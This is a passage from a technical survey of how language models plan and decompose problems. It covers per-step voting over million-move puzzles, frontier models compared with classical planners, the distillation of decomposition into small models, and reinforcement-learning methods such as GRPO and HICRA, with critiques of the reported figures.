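His other objection, that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles are impossible, is hard to dispute. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with limits on who may be left together. If the boat holds three, there is no solution for more than five pairs, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also points out. Shojaee and colleagues had tested larger numbers of pairs and counted every answer as a failure, so those results don't measure planning ability. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet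 also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

### A million moves, one call at a time

If long outputs are the problem, a program can avoid them by splitting the task into many short model calls. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that makes a separate call for every Tower of Hanoi move. Each call receives the information needed for that move and returns the move and the resulting position, which the program passes to the next call. The model therefore never sees a long history that could confuse it.

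Separate calls alone wouldn't be enough, because a million steps at 99.9% accuracy would almost certainly include a mistake. MAKER therefore asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If each call is right 99% of the time, a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in a million, which still gives only a 34% chance of completing the 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks without an error. A lead of four reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in 96 million and raises the chance of a perfect run to 99%.

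The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a model makes the same mistake every time it sees a certain position, voting will select that mistake. To reduce this risk, MAKER throws out answers with warning signs such as incorrect formatting, which Meyerson and colleagues treat as a hint that the reasoning may also be wrong. The system completed more than a million steps without an error, using relatively small, non-reasoning models.

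Meyerson and colleagues supplied the decomposition themselves, and they state that finding good decompositions automatically remains an open question. Voting can correct errors only within a step, so it can't fix a bad division of the task. MAKER shows that a language model can execute an extremely long plan when people have already divided it into small enough steps.

### Frontier models on harder planning problems

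More recent models have overcome most of these failures. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in 2026. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench's standard Blocksworld set.

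The models had no tools. Their prompt contained the formal rules, the problem, a list of common pitfalls and two solved examples from other domains. A program checked every plan. For comparison, three classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. The table gives the number of problems solved, first with normal names and then with every name replaced by a random string, which makes no difference to the classical planners.

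| | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's narrow lead depends on the mix of domains, since it beat the best classical planner in four and lost in the other four. It did especially well where plans repeat the same pattern of actions. In a domain about making sandwiches, for example, it solved 44 of 45 problems and the best planner solved 31. In a domain about planetary rovers, it solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. The planners run on a single processor core and usually finish within seconds, whereas the language models need large clusters of specialised chips. The test accepted any valid plan, and classical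 planners are still clearly ahead when the task is to find the shortest one.

The results with random names matter more for the old dispute. With the disguise, o1-preview lost almost half of its correct answers on tiny problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 6% on much larger ones. Recognising the disguised domains, which could have let Gemini use remembered solutions, doesn't seem to have been what kept its score up. In its reasoning, it often recognised a domain from its structure, for instance by identifying a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid as Sokoban. But it did this for four of the eight domains and never for the other four, and the disguise lowered its score by a net seven problems in each group.

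Corrêa and colleagues also examined how Gemini 3.1 Pro solved Blocksworld. It often moved every block to the table and then built the required stacks, which is the general method that Stechly and colleagues had to spell out for GPT-4 two years earlier. The prompt did not describe this method, so the model broke the problem down on its own, and it carried out the resulting steps on problems far larger than those on which earlier models failed. The method is well known and may well have been in the training data, so this is better evidence that the model can apply a general procedure than that it invented one.

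## Teaching small models to decompose, 2022–2024

In 2022 only very large models could decompose problems from a prompt, and they were expensive to run. Researchers could collect these models' worked decompositions cheaply, so they began to fine-tune much smaller models on them. A model trained this way doesn't need examples in its prompt.

### One model to ask, another to answer

In *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models*, Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan (2022) trained versions of GPT-2 using sub-questions that GPT-3 had written for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The largest model they trained on GSM8K had 774 million parameters, less than half a percent of GPT-3's 175 billion.

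One student model learned to write the sub-questions and another learned to answer them. In one problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. The first model writes two sub-questions, how many bolts of white fibre the robe takes and how many bolts it takes in total. The second answers them in order, getting one and then three.

| Training of the 774-million-parameter student | GSM8K problems solved |
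|---|---|
| Final answers only | 4.62% |
| Human-written steps | 14.10% |
| Steps and sub-questions, in one model | 13.25% |
| Steps and sub-questions, in separate asker and answerer | 17.89% |
| Answerer alone, with GPT-3's sub-questions supplied in the test | 21.08% |

Splitting the roles between two models helped, though two models also have twice as many parameters as one. Adding sub-questions to a single model's text didn't help. The result in the last row is about equal to that of a fine-tuned six-billion-parameter GPT-3, but it overstates the student's ability. GPT-3 was given the correct solutions when it wrote those sub-questions, so they reveal part of the plan.

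The asker was the weaker of the two models. It wrote the same number of sub-questions as GPT-3 for only 42% of problems, but for 80% when it also received the equations from the solution. A different number isn't always a mistake, but a model that needs the equations to write its sub-questions isn't doing much planning.

Shridhar and colleagues also tried to make the decomposition implicit by training the answering model to write the whole chain of steps without being given sub-questions at test time. It solved 8.18% of the problems, fewer than a student model trained only on the human-written steps, so training with sub-questions didn't help the model when it had to work without them.

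### Planning tokens

In *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens*, Wang, Caccia and colleagues (2023) replaced the written sub-question with special tokens. They added a few of these to the model's vocabulary, each standing for a kind of reasoning step, and inserted the appropriate ones before every step in the training solutions. Fine-tuning on these solutions taught the model to write a planning token before each step.

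Suppose Chenny is 10, Alyana is four years younger, and Anne is two years older than Alyana. In the simplest version of the method, the model writes a subtraction token before working out that Alyana is 6, and an addition token before working out that Anne is 8. In the other versions, an algorithm chooses the categories. The researchers run each solution through a language model and average the model's internal activity over each step to get a vector. The algorithm then sorts similar vectors into a few groups. The best version sorted them with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it.

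Extra tokens allow a model more computation even if they mean nothing, so Wang and colleagues also trained comparison models with identical tokens before every step. The figures are average accuracy in percent. The average for the smallest model covers three math datasets, and the averages for the others also include a set of yes-or-no questions.

| | Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) | Llama 2 (7 billion) | Llama 2 (13 billion) |
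|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without extra tokens | 13.5 | 34.9 | 40.7 |
| Identical tokens | 17.6 | 35.5 | 42.2 |
| Planning tokens from the autoencoder | 17.8 | 37.8 | 43.9 |

Nearly all of the smallest model's gain came from having more tokens, while the information in the tokens added about two points for the other two models. Tokens for the four arithmetic operations, the categories a person would probably choose, were unreliable and lowered the largest model's GSM8K score from 44.6% to 41.9%.

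The gains were larger on problems with long solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model also attended more to the learned tokens than to ordinary words. Attention measures how heavily a model draws on each earlier token, but high attention to a token doesn't show that it determines the step. One could test that by swapping an addition token for a multiplication token and seeing whether the arithmetic changes.

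A planning token describes only the next step rather than a whole plan. It resembles the name of an option in reinforcement learning, since the same few tokens recur across thousands of problems. *Semformer* (2024) went further and trained planning tokens to predict a compressed representation of the text to come. Its model reached nearly perfect accuracy on a small path-finding problem that requires looking ahead.

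### Swapping the decomposer and the solver

*Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), from Apple and the University of Michigan, is the most direct study of whether decomposition can be distilled separately from solving. Wu, Bai and colleagues expected decomposition to be easier to distill than solving because it takes less knowledge. For example, a person can split "who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" into two questions about age and a comparison without knowing either man's age.

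Their teacher was GPT-3.5 and their student was Vicuna-13B, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters. The experiment had four parts:

1. GPT-3.5 splits each training question into at most three sub-questions, without answering them.
2. One copy of Vicuna trains to write the same sub-questions.
3. Another copy trains to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to the sub-questions and to the original question.
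4. In the test, a decomposer writes all the sub-questions at once and a solver answers them, with either model in either role.

The researchers also trained a second decomposer only on sub-questions that had led GPT-3.5 to the right answer. GSM8K scores are the percentage of problems solved, and scores on DROP, the set of questions about paragraphs, are F1 scores.

| Decomposer | Solver | GSM8K | DROP |
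|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3.5 | 20.32 | 46.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.13 | 55.73 |
| Vicuna, untrained | GPT-3.5 | 62.93 | 47.13 |
| Vicuna, trained | GPT-3.5 | 67.02 | 55.19 |
| Vicuna, trained on screened sub-questions | GPT-3.5 | 67.78 | 57.97 |
| Vicuna, trained on screened sub-questions from the other dataset | GPT-3.5 | 63.15 | 51.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, untrained | 28.13 | 21.29 |
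| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained | 48.98 | 13.37 |

A system that uses GPT-3.5 to both decompose and solve problems does about as well when a trained Vicuna replaces it as the decomposer, but much worse when a trained Vicuna replaces it as the solver. Wu and colleagues conclude that decomposition is easier to distill than solving.

The GSM8K figures are weak support for this, because Vicuna already decomposed problems nearly as well as the teacher. Its sub-questions were within 2.2 points of the teacher's before training, and training added 4.1. Training the solver added 20.9 points, but the solver had more room to improve.

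DROP is better evidence for the decomposer. Untrained Vicuna's sub-questions were almost useless there, and training closed 94% of the gap to GPT-3.5's.

But the solver's 13.37 on DROP is misleading. It is lower than the untrained model's score partly because the trained solver sometimes gave the answer to a sub-question as its final answer. When Wu and colleagues trained it to give only the final answer, it scored 53.17, close to GPT-3.5's 55.73, so solving was quite easy to distill on DROP with the right training format. The sub-questions contributed almost nothing: when trained on the correct answers instead of GPT-3.5's, the solver scored 72.55 with them and 72.29 without them. The same format failed on GSM8K, where the solver scored only 5.46% because it needs to write out its arithmetic.

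### The 20% baseline

Most of the jump from 20.32% to 65.13% on GSM8K probably comes from writing any reasoning at all, rather than from decomposition. The paper's estimates put the cost of the single-stage run at about a sixtieth of the two-stage solver's, so GPT-3.5 can't have written much more than an answer. GPT-4o shows a similar jump without sub-questions. In *Chain of Draft* (2025), it scored 53.3% on GSM8K when it answered immediately and 95.4% with chain of thought.

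Ordinary chain of thought would probably have beaten the two-stage system. *ChainLM* (2024) reports 76.5% for ChatGPT before any refinement of its prompts. The limit of three sub-questions may have lowered the two-stage system's score. Wu and colleagues chose that limit because it worked best on a sample of DROP, but GSM8K problems take up to eight steps. *ChainLM* also reports that ChatGPT scored 53.6% when limited to three reasoning steps and 63.2% when limited to five.

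### Transfer to other problems and other solvers

If a decomposer has learned a reusable skill, training it on one kind of question should help it with another. Wu and colleagues' results are at best weak evidence of this. They emphasise that a decomposer trained on one dataset and tested on the other did only slightly worse than GPT-3.5, but comparing it with the untrained model is more informative. On GSM8K, a decomposer trained on DROP led to about three more correct answers among 1,319 problems, which is no evidence of transfer. On DROP, a decomposer trained on GSM8K gained 3.9 points, compared with 10.8 for one trained on DROP itself.

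Training on a different subject did not harm the decomposer, but it greatly harmed the solver. A solver trained on DROP scored 11.30% on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 7.98 on DROP, both far below untrained Vicuna.

The trained decomposer also worked with solvers it had never been paired with in training. On samples of the two datasets:

| Solver | GSM8K, untrained decomposer | GSM8K, trained | DROP, untrained decomposer | DROP, trained |
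|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 29.5 | 31.5 | 26.56 | 33.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.0 | 66.5 | 47.31 | 61.94 |
| GPT-4 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 79.40 | 81.02 |

Since the solver is the same in each comparison, the sub-questions must be affecting its answers. This is only partial evidence for the causal test because, although the solver is prompted to answer the sub-questions, the scores don't show whether it did so or solved the problem another way.

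A single example in the prompt achieved much of what training did. Given one worked decomposition, Vicuna without decomposition training raised GPT-4's score on the GSM8K sample from 88.5% to 91.5%, the same improvement that training had produced, and GPT-3.5's from 57.0% to 61.5%. This fits the view that training mostly stored a prompt layout in the model's parameters.

The experiment does not test whether a model decomposes problems unprompted, because a program sends every question to the decomposer. The trained decomposer was also poor at solving problems. Given the same sub-questions, it scored 5.99% on GSM8K, compared with 28.35% for Vicuna without this training, possibly because it kept writing questions instead of answering them. The training had made it a specialised component and had not improved its own problem solving.

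Wu and colleagues also compared their fixed list of sub-questions with self-ask, in which the model sees each answer before writing the next question. GPT-3.5 both wrote and answered the sub-questions. The fixed list scored 65.13% on GSM8K, and self-ask scored 62.92%. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-step questions, the fixed list scored 54.4% and self-ask 53.6%, a difference of one question. Self-ask used 2.3 times as many tokens on GSM8K and four times as many on Bamboogle. Interaction wasn't worth the extra tokens on these benchmarks, though it may be in a game like ALFWorld.

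### Easy to copy, hard to acquire

Small models can quickly learn to decompose problems, even though they didn't learn to do so in their original training. Wu and colleagues suggest that the skill is hard to acquire, and that a large model extracts it from an enormous amount of text. They suggest that some demonstrations are then enough to teach it to a small model, because it is abstract and requires few facts. They compare this, with some reservations, to the difference between discovering a theorem in physics and learning it from someone else.

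The results on DROP fit this explanation, but those on GSM8K don't, because Vicuna could already decompose the problems. Even this "untrained" decomposer may have learned some of the skill from ChatGPT, since Vicuna's developers made it by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on users' conversations with ChatGPT.

Smaller models find it harder to learn to decompose problems by imitation. In *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models*, Tarasov and Shridhar (2024) collected 22,419 sets of sub-questions that ChatGPT wrote for GSM8K problems and trained models of up to 345 million parameters on them. When ChatGPT solved the problems, it reached the right answer 68.2% of the time using its own sub-questions and 57.6% using those from the best small model, even after the researchers discarded training examples that had led to wrong answers. Training with rewards worked no better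 than imitation. Thousands of demonstrations were not enough for these models, though a few may be enough for a 13-billion-parameter model that nearly has the skill.

Tarasov and Shridhar also found that ChatGPT was poor at judging its own sub-questions. The answer was right 72% of the time when ChatGPT rated every sub-question as useful, and still right 62% of the time when it rated at least one as not useful.

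### Good sub-questions for whom?

Using one decomposer with different solvers assumes that a good split is good for any solver. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on tasks where a system must find a program from examples of its input and output. One task turns the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4] by subtracting 2 from each number, keeping the positive results and doubling them. The decomposer predicts the list after the first operation, which should be [7, −1, 2, −2, −1], and a separate solver writes code that produces that list.

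A decomposer trained to imitate the correct intermediate lists might predict [7, 0, 2, 3, −1]. Three of the five numbers are right, but no single operation can produce this list, because the operation would have to turn one 1 into 0 and the other into −1. Zenkner and colleagues therefore trained a second decomposer that also received a reward for sub-goals that let the solver write the correct code.

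| On one set of list problems | Imitation only | Imitation and solver feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-goals identical to the reference | 79.2% | 31.7% |
| Steps for which the solver wrote the reference code | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| Whole tasks solved | 66.5% | 73.6% |
| Tasks solved with longer programs than in training | 33.3% | 40.7% |

The decomposer that copied the reference sub-goals more faithfully was less useful. The solver completed 94.7% of ordinary tasks when it received the exact reference sub-goals, but sub-goals that were nearly right caused problems. A version of the experiment with Llama 3.1 had a similar result, with 69 of 200 tasks solved instead of 61, but a difference that size would occur by chance about one time in ten.

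Some decompositions do suit many solvers. *SCOPE* (2026) searched for ways to break written policies into simple checks, using the small model GPT-5.4-nano to carry them out. Without further adjustment, the same decompositions raised the average accuracy of five other models by 13 to 22 points. According to *SCOPE*, the simpler the checks, the more likely a decomposition is to work with another model.

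## Planning that emerges from reinforcement learning, 2024–2026

Vicuna and the other small models learned to decompose problems by copying sub-questions written by a larger model. Outcome-based reinforcement learning provides no such examples, yet models trained this way began to set sub-goals, check their work and abandon failing approaches without being told to.

OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known example. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1 had learned through reinforcement learning to break tricky steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes, and try another approach when one wasn't working. On the 2024 AIME, a demanding exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. But OpenAI didn't explain the training algorithm. It also published only a few full chains of thought and showed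 users summaries of the rest, so outsiders couldn't measure how often o1 set sub-goals or whether doing so helped.

### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a working method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The most useful evidence comes from R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a base model, one that has only learned to predict text. The better-known R1 first learned from thousands of examples of readable reasoning, so it could have copied its habits from them.

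DeepSeek prompted R1-Zero to reason before answering, but the prompt didn't mention plans, sub-goals or checking. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags. It left worked solutions out of this training because people's solutions often omit steps such as checking and might limit what the model tries. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

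The algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers, 16 in R1-Zero's case.
2. A program gives each answer a reward $r_i$.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward to get each answer's advantage, $A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$.
4. Training makes every token in an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

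If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives the right answer an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. DeepSeek also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the advantages but not their proportions. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question's answers.

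Two safeguards limit how far each update can move the model. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

so once a token's probability has moved far enough in the rewarded direction, moving it further earns nothing. A separate penalty grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. The older algorithm PPO has similar limits, but it trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate the reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

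GRPO has no term for planning, but it can still make planning more common. Suppose half of a model's attempts begin by stating a sub-goal, and 50% of those succeed, compared with 25% of the others. The average reward is 0.375, so attempts with a sub-goal have an average advantage of +0.125 and the others have −0.125. Over many questions, the model will state sub-goals more often. This would happen even if the sub-goals didn't help and merely accompanied more careful arithmetic, because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all current methods still assign credit from the result of the whole answer.

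### How much of this was new to the model

DeepSeek's evidence is stronger for backtracking than for sub-goals. Three experts chose words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and these words appeared five to seven times as often by the end of training. R1-Zero's answers also became much longer, which would raise the count by itself. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common after about step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which may explain some of the later increase.

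In DeepSeek's best-known example, an intermediate version of the model tries to solve the equation $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. It squares both sides, gets a fourth-degree equation, and writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here". It then goes back to the start and squares both sides again. The printed excerpt shows the model interrupting itself but not finding a better plan.

R1-Zero's pretraining data probably included this kind of reasoning, too. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training text contained many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and a significant volume of mathematical and programming reasoning. The company says the base model could already generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones and improve them.

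Three years before R1, decomposition depended on worked examples in the prompt. R1's training removed that need. DeepSeek found that such examples consistently made the model worse, and recommends describing the problem without them.

### Habits a base model needs first

If reinforcement learning amplifies what a model already does, its results should depend heavily on the starting model. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two three-billion-parameter base models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way on Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24 but with a target that varies. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

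Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviors in the models' text: checking results, backtracking, setting sub-goals, and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. To test whether the behaviors mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show chosen combinations of them. After reinforcement learning, this fine-tuned Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

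Llama did equally well when all the solutions it had learned from were wrong, as long as they displayed the habits. Fine-tuning it on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text of the same length, left it at about 30–35%. So it seems to have needed the habits rather than correct solutions or more tokens.

The need for sub-goals is much less clear. Every set of examples with any of the habits included backtracking, and backtracking alone was enough for a large improvement. When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking but made sub-goals and working backwards less common. Sub-goals persisted when the examples paired them only with backtracking. This fits the counts in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, where training for reasoning greatly changed how often models corrected themselves but barely changed how often they planned.

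A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes only three operations, so it requires little planning. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful habits to depend on the task. They also showed that a model can learn the habits from more general text, by continuing Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of rewritten math documents rich in the four habits. Llama again matched Qwen after reinforcement learning. A similar amount of math text with few of the habits helped little. *SkillFactory* proposes supplying missing habits by fine-tuning a model on its own answers, rearranged to show those habits.

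### Labelling phrases as planning

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning first makes a model reliable at carrying out steps, and that most of the later improvement comes from better strategy. The model has no separate planner and writes its strategy and steps in a single text, so the researchers needed a way to tell which words were planning.

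Their method looks for phrases that many solutions share:

1. Collect every sequence of three to five words from a large set of successful solutions.
2. Turn each sequence into a vector that represents its meaning, and group similar ones, so that different wordings of the same move count together.
3. Count how many solutions contain at least one phrase from each group.
4. Keep the 20% of groups that appear in the most solutions.

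A token counts as planning if it belongs to a phrase that recurs across many different problems, such as "let's try a different approach". All other tokens, including calculations and formatting, count as execution. The rationale is that a recurring phrase is more likely to organise the reasoning than to carry out a particular calculation.

### The two phases

Wang and colleagues tracked both kinds of token in eight models during training. In the first phase, the perplexity of execution tokens falls sharply, which means the model assigns higher probability to the steps it writes. The model also becomes more certain about which execution token to write next.

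In the second phase, the planning phrases become more varied. Wang and colleagues measure this as semantic entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is phrase $i$'s share of all the planning phrases in the model's answers. A model that uses four phrases equally often has an entropy of 1.39, and one that uses 16 equally often has 2.77. As this number rises, answers become longer and accuracy improves. The variety of the steps that follow a given planning phrase stays about the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model is finding new ways to combine skills it has already mastered, and that sudden "aha moments" occur when it discovers a useful strategy.

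The phases overlap, and not every model goes through both. Qwen3-4B-Instruct and two models that also read images had little or no first phase, perhaps because they could already carry out the steps reliably. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B went through the first phase but never moved on to more varied planning, and its performance stalled and then declined.

Variety and accuracy rise together, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. Longer answers have room for more kinds of phrase even if the plans are no better. Wang and colleagues also have some evidence that doesn't depend on their phrase list. They asked GPT-4o for the main reason behind each wrong answer, and strategic errors fell more than other errors in every model they show. But in Qwen2.5-7B-Base the other errors didn't fall at all, which doesn't fit well with the claim that training improves execution first. Their explanation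 is that flawed strategies still led to wrong answers after execution had improved.

### Extra credit for planning phrases

GRPO gives the same credit to every token in an answer. If strategy is what holds a model back, this wastes much of the training on words that matter less. Wang and colleagues therefore propose hierarchy-aware credit assignment, or HICRA, which changes the advantage of planning tokens to

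$$A^{\text{HICRA}} = A + 0.2\,|A|$$

and leaves other tokens alone. Planning tokens get 20% more credit in a successful answer and 20% less blame in an unsuccessful one. For the group of four answers described earlier:

| Answers | Reward | GRPO advantage | HICRA advantage of planning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 1 | +0.75 | +0.90 |
| Each of three wrong answers | 0 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
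| Sum over the group | | 0 | +0.30 |

A planning phrase that appears equally often in right and wrong answers gets no net credit under GRPO but positive net credit under HICRA, so HICRA favours planning phrases whether or not they help.

HICRA can reward phrases that are more common in wrong answers. Suppose a phrase appears once in a fraction $a$ of right answers and once in a fraction $b$ of wrong ones. In a group like this one, its expected net credit is $0.75a - 0.75b$ under GRPO and $0.90a - 0.60b$ under HICRA. The HICRA credit is positive whenever $a$ is more than two-thirds of $b$, and this threshold is the same for any mix of right and wrong answers. A phrase that appears in 21% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would therefore lose credit under GRPO but gain it under HICRA.

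One reasonable argument for leniency is that a sound plan can end in a wrong answer because of an arithmetic slip, and GRPO then penalizes the plan along with the slip. Wang and colleagues also want the model to keep exploring strategies instead of settling on one too early. But HICRA treats bad plans just as leniently, so it rewards planning language in general and relies on the ordinary advantage to separate good plans from bad ones.

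### What HICRA achieved

The table shows accuracy in percent on the 2024 AIME and on MATH-500, the set of competition-style problems.

| Model | AIME, GRPO | AIME, HICRA | MATH-500, GRPO | MATH-500, HICRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.5 | 73.1 | 96.2 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.9 | 31.0 | 83.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 16.3 | 18.8 | 77.6 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.9 | 8.3 | 53.0 | 54.8 |

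The gain for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the AIME is 4.6 points, although the paper lists it as 5.4. The set has only 30 problems, so this gain amounts to between one and two more problems solved per attempt. HICRA scored higher than GRPO in 27 of 30 comparisons across five text models and six problem sets, which is more convincing than any single result.

HICRA looks less impressive next to Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Base without treating planning phrases specially. The two models have identical scores on four of the six test sets, and each leads on one of the other two. Four identical scores are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the table may contain a copying error.

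On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HICRA did worse than GRPO on two sets and only slightly better on the other four. Wang and colleagues think that encouraging a model to explore strategies is counterproductive if it can't reliably carry them out.

Rewarding variety in all tokens made answers longer without consistently making them more accurate, which suggests that it matters which tokens get the extra credit. A closer comparison would give the same 20% adjustment to equally common phrases that have nothing to do with planning. Without it, the results show that HICRA usually helps Qwen models, but not that it does so by improving their plans.

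### What the phrases leave out

Wang and colleagues' printed list has many phrases that sound like planning, such as "let's break this down" and "the first step is". It also has "but", "so", "now", "since" and "okay", even though the procedure they describe collects only sequences of at least three words. A word like "so" doesn't reliably signal planning, because a model can write it before a new strategy or before the result of 2 + 2.

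In a check of the list, removing a random 30% of it left the semantic entropy curves looking the same. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few particular phrases, but not that the phrases mark planning, because a random 70% of a bad list would also give much the same curves as the full list.

More seriously, the labels cover the words that introduce a sub-goal and often miss the sub-goal itself. In Mrs. Lim's milk problem, a model might write "we need to find how many gallons she sold". The list contains "need to find" but not "how many gallons she sold", so HICRA gives the extra credit only to "need to find". It would treat that phrase the same way if the model had set out to find how many gallons she kept, which is useless because the problem already states it.

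Planning and checking can also continue without the words that usually signal them. Gandhi and colleagues noticed that Qwen at first wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later in training it tried one combination after another until it found the answer. Searching for such phrases would detect less checking, even though the model was still rejecting wrong combinations.

An alternative is to label each step by its function. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a language model to sort the steps of a solution, and counts a step as setting a sub-goal only if it explicitly proposes an intermediate target before working on it. That definition would exclude "so" and "okay". However, the labels depend on the classifying model's judgement, and a step can propose a target that later steps don't address.

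### Better timing or new skills

Gandhi and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning builds on habits that are already there. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this more directly by trying to turn a base model back into a reasoning model without changing its parameters. Their method has three parts:

1. Sort the sentences that the reasoning model writes into 5 to 15 categories, using its internal activity. The categories are kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result.
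2. For each category, find a vector that makes the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model would write, when added to the base model's internal activity.
3. Run the two models side by side. The base model writes the answer. Wherever the two disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activity selects a category, and the program adds that category's vector to the base model.

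If this hybrid does nearly as well as the reasoning model, then the base model could already carry out the steps but mainly failed to use them at the right time. The table gives accuracy for two reasoning models built from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by distillation from DeepSeek-R1.

| Training and test | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model |
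|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, MATH-500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| Distillation, GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% |
| Distillation, MATH-500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |

Across four models trained by reinforcement learning and three sets of problems, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model. The paper reports 11% for distilled models, but the four distilled models in its table average 8%. The average reaches 11% only when QwQ-32B is included, and that model learned from demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches new ones.

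The choice of step matters. With the vector for a random category, the hybrids for two of the models closed only 20–28% of the gap, compared with about 77% for the full method. Random vectors made the base model worse. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the program intervened on only about 5–12% of tokens, too few to determine whole solutions.

The base model may still have lacked some of the skills. Venhoff and colleagues fitted the vectors to text from the reasoning model, so they may carry some of what training added. The two larger hybrids closed only about half of the gap on the harder math problems, and the remaining half could include new skills. For distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues accept that their method may have failed to find the right vectors.

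Deciding when to check, go back or set a sub-goal is much of what a planner does, and the hybrid needs the reasoning model throughout to make those decisions. In Sutton and colleagues' definition, an option has three parts, one of which is the set of states in which it may start. If reinforcement learning teaches a model where each of its routines applies, it supplies that part, even if the routine itself came from earlier training.

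### Tests of new combinations

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue instead that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. On this view, reversing a word and doubling its letters are two skills, and reliably doing one after the other is a third. A model may manage each alone but fail at the combination, much as GPT-3 could answer both halves of a two-step question and still get the whole question wrong.

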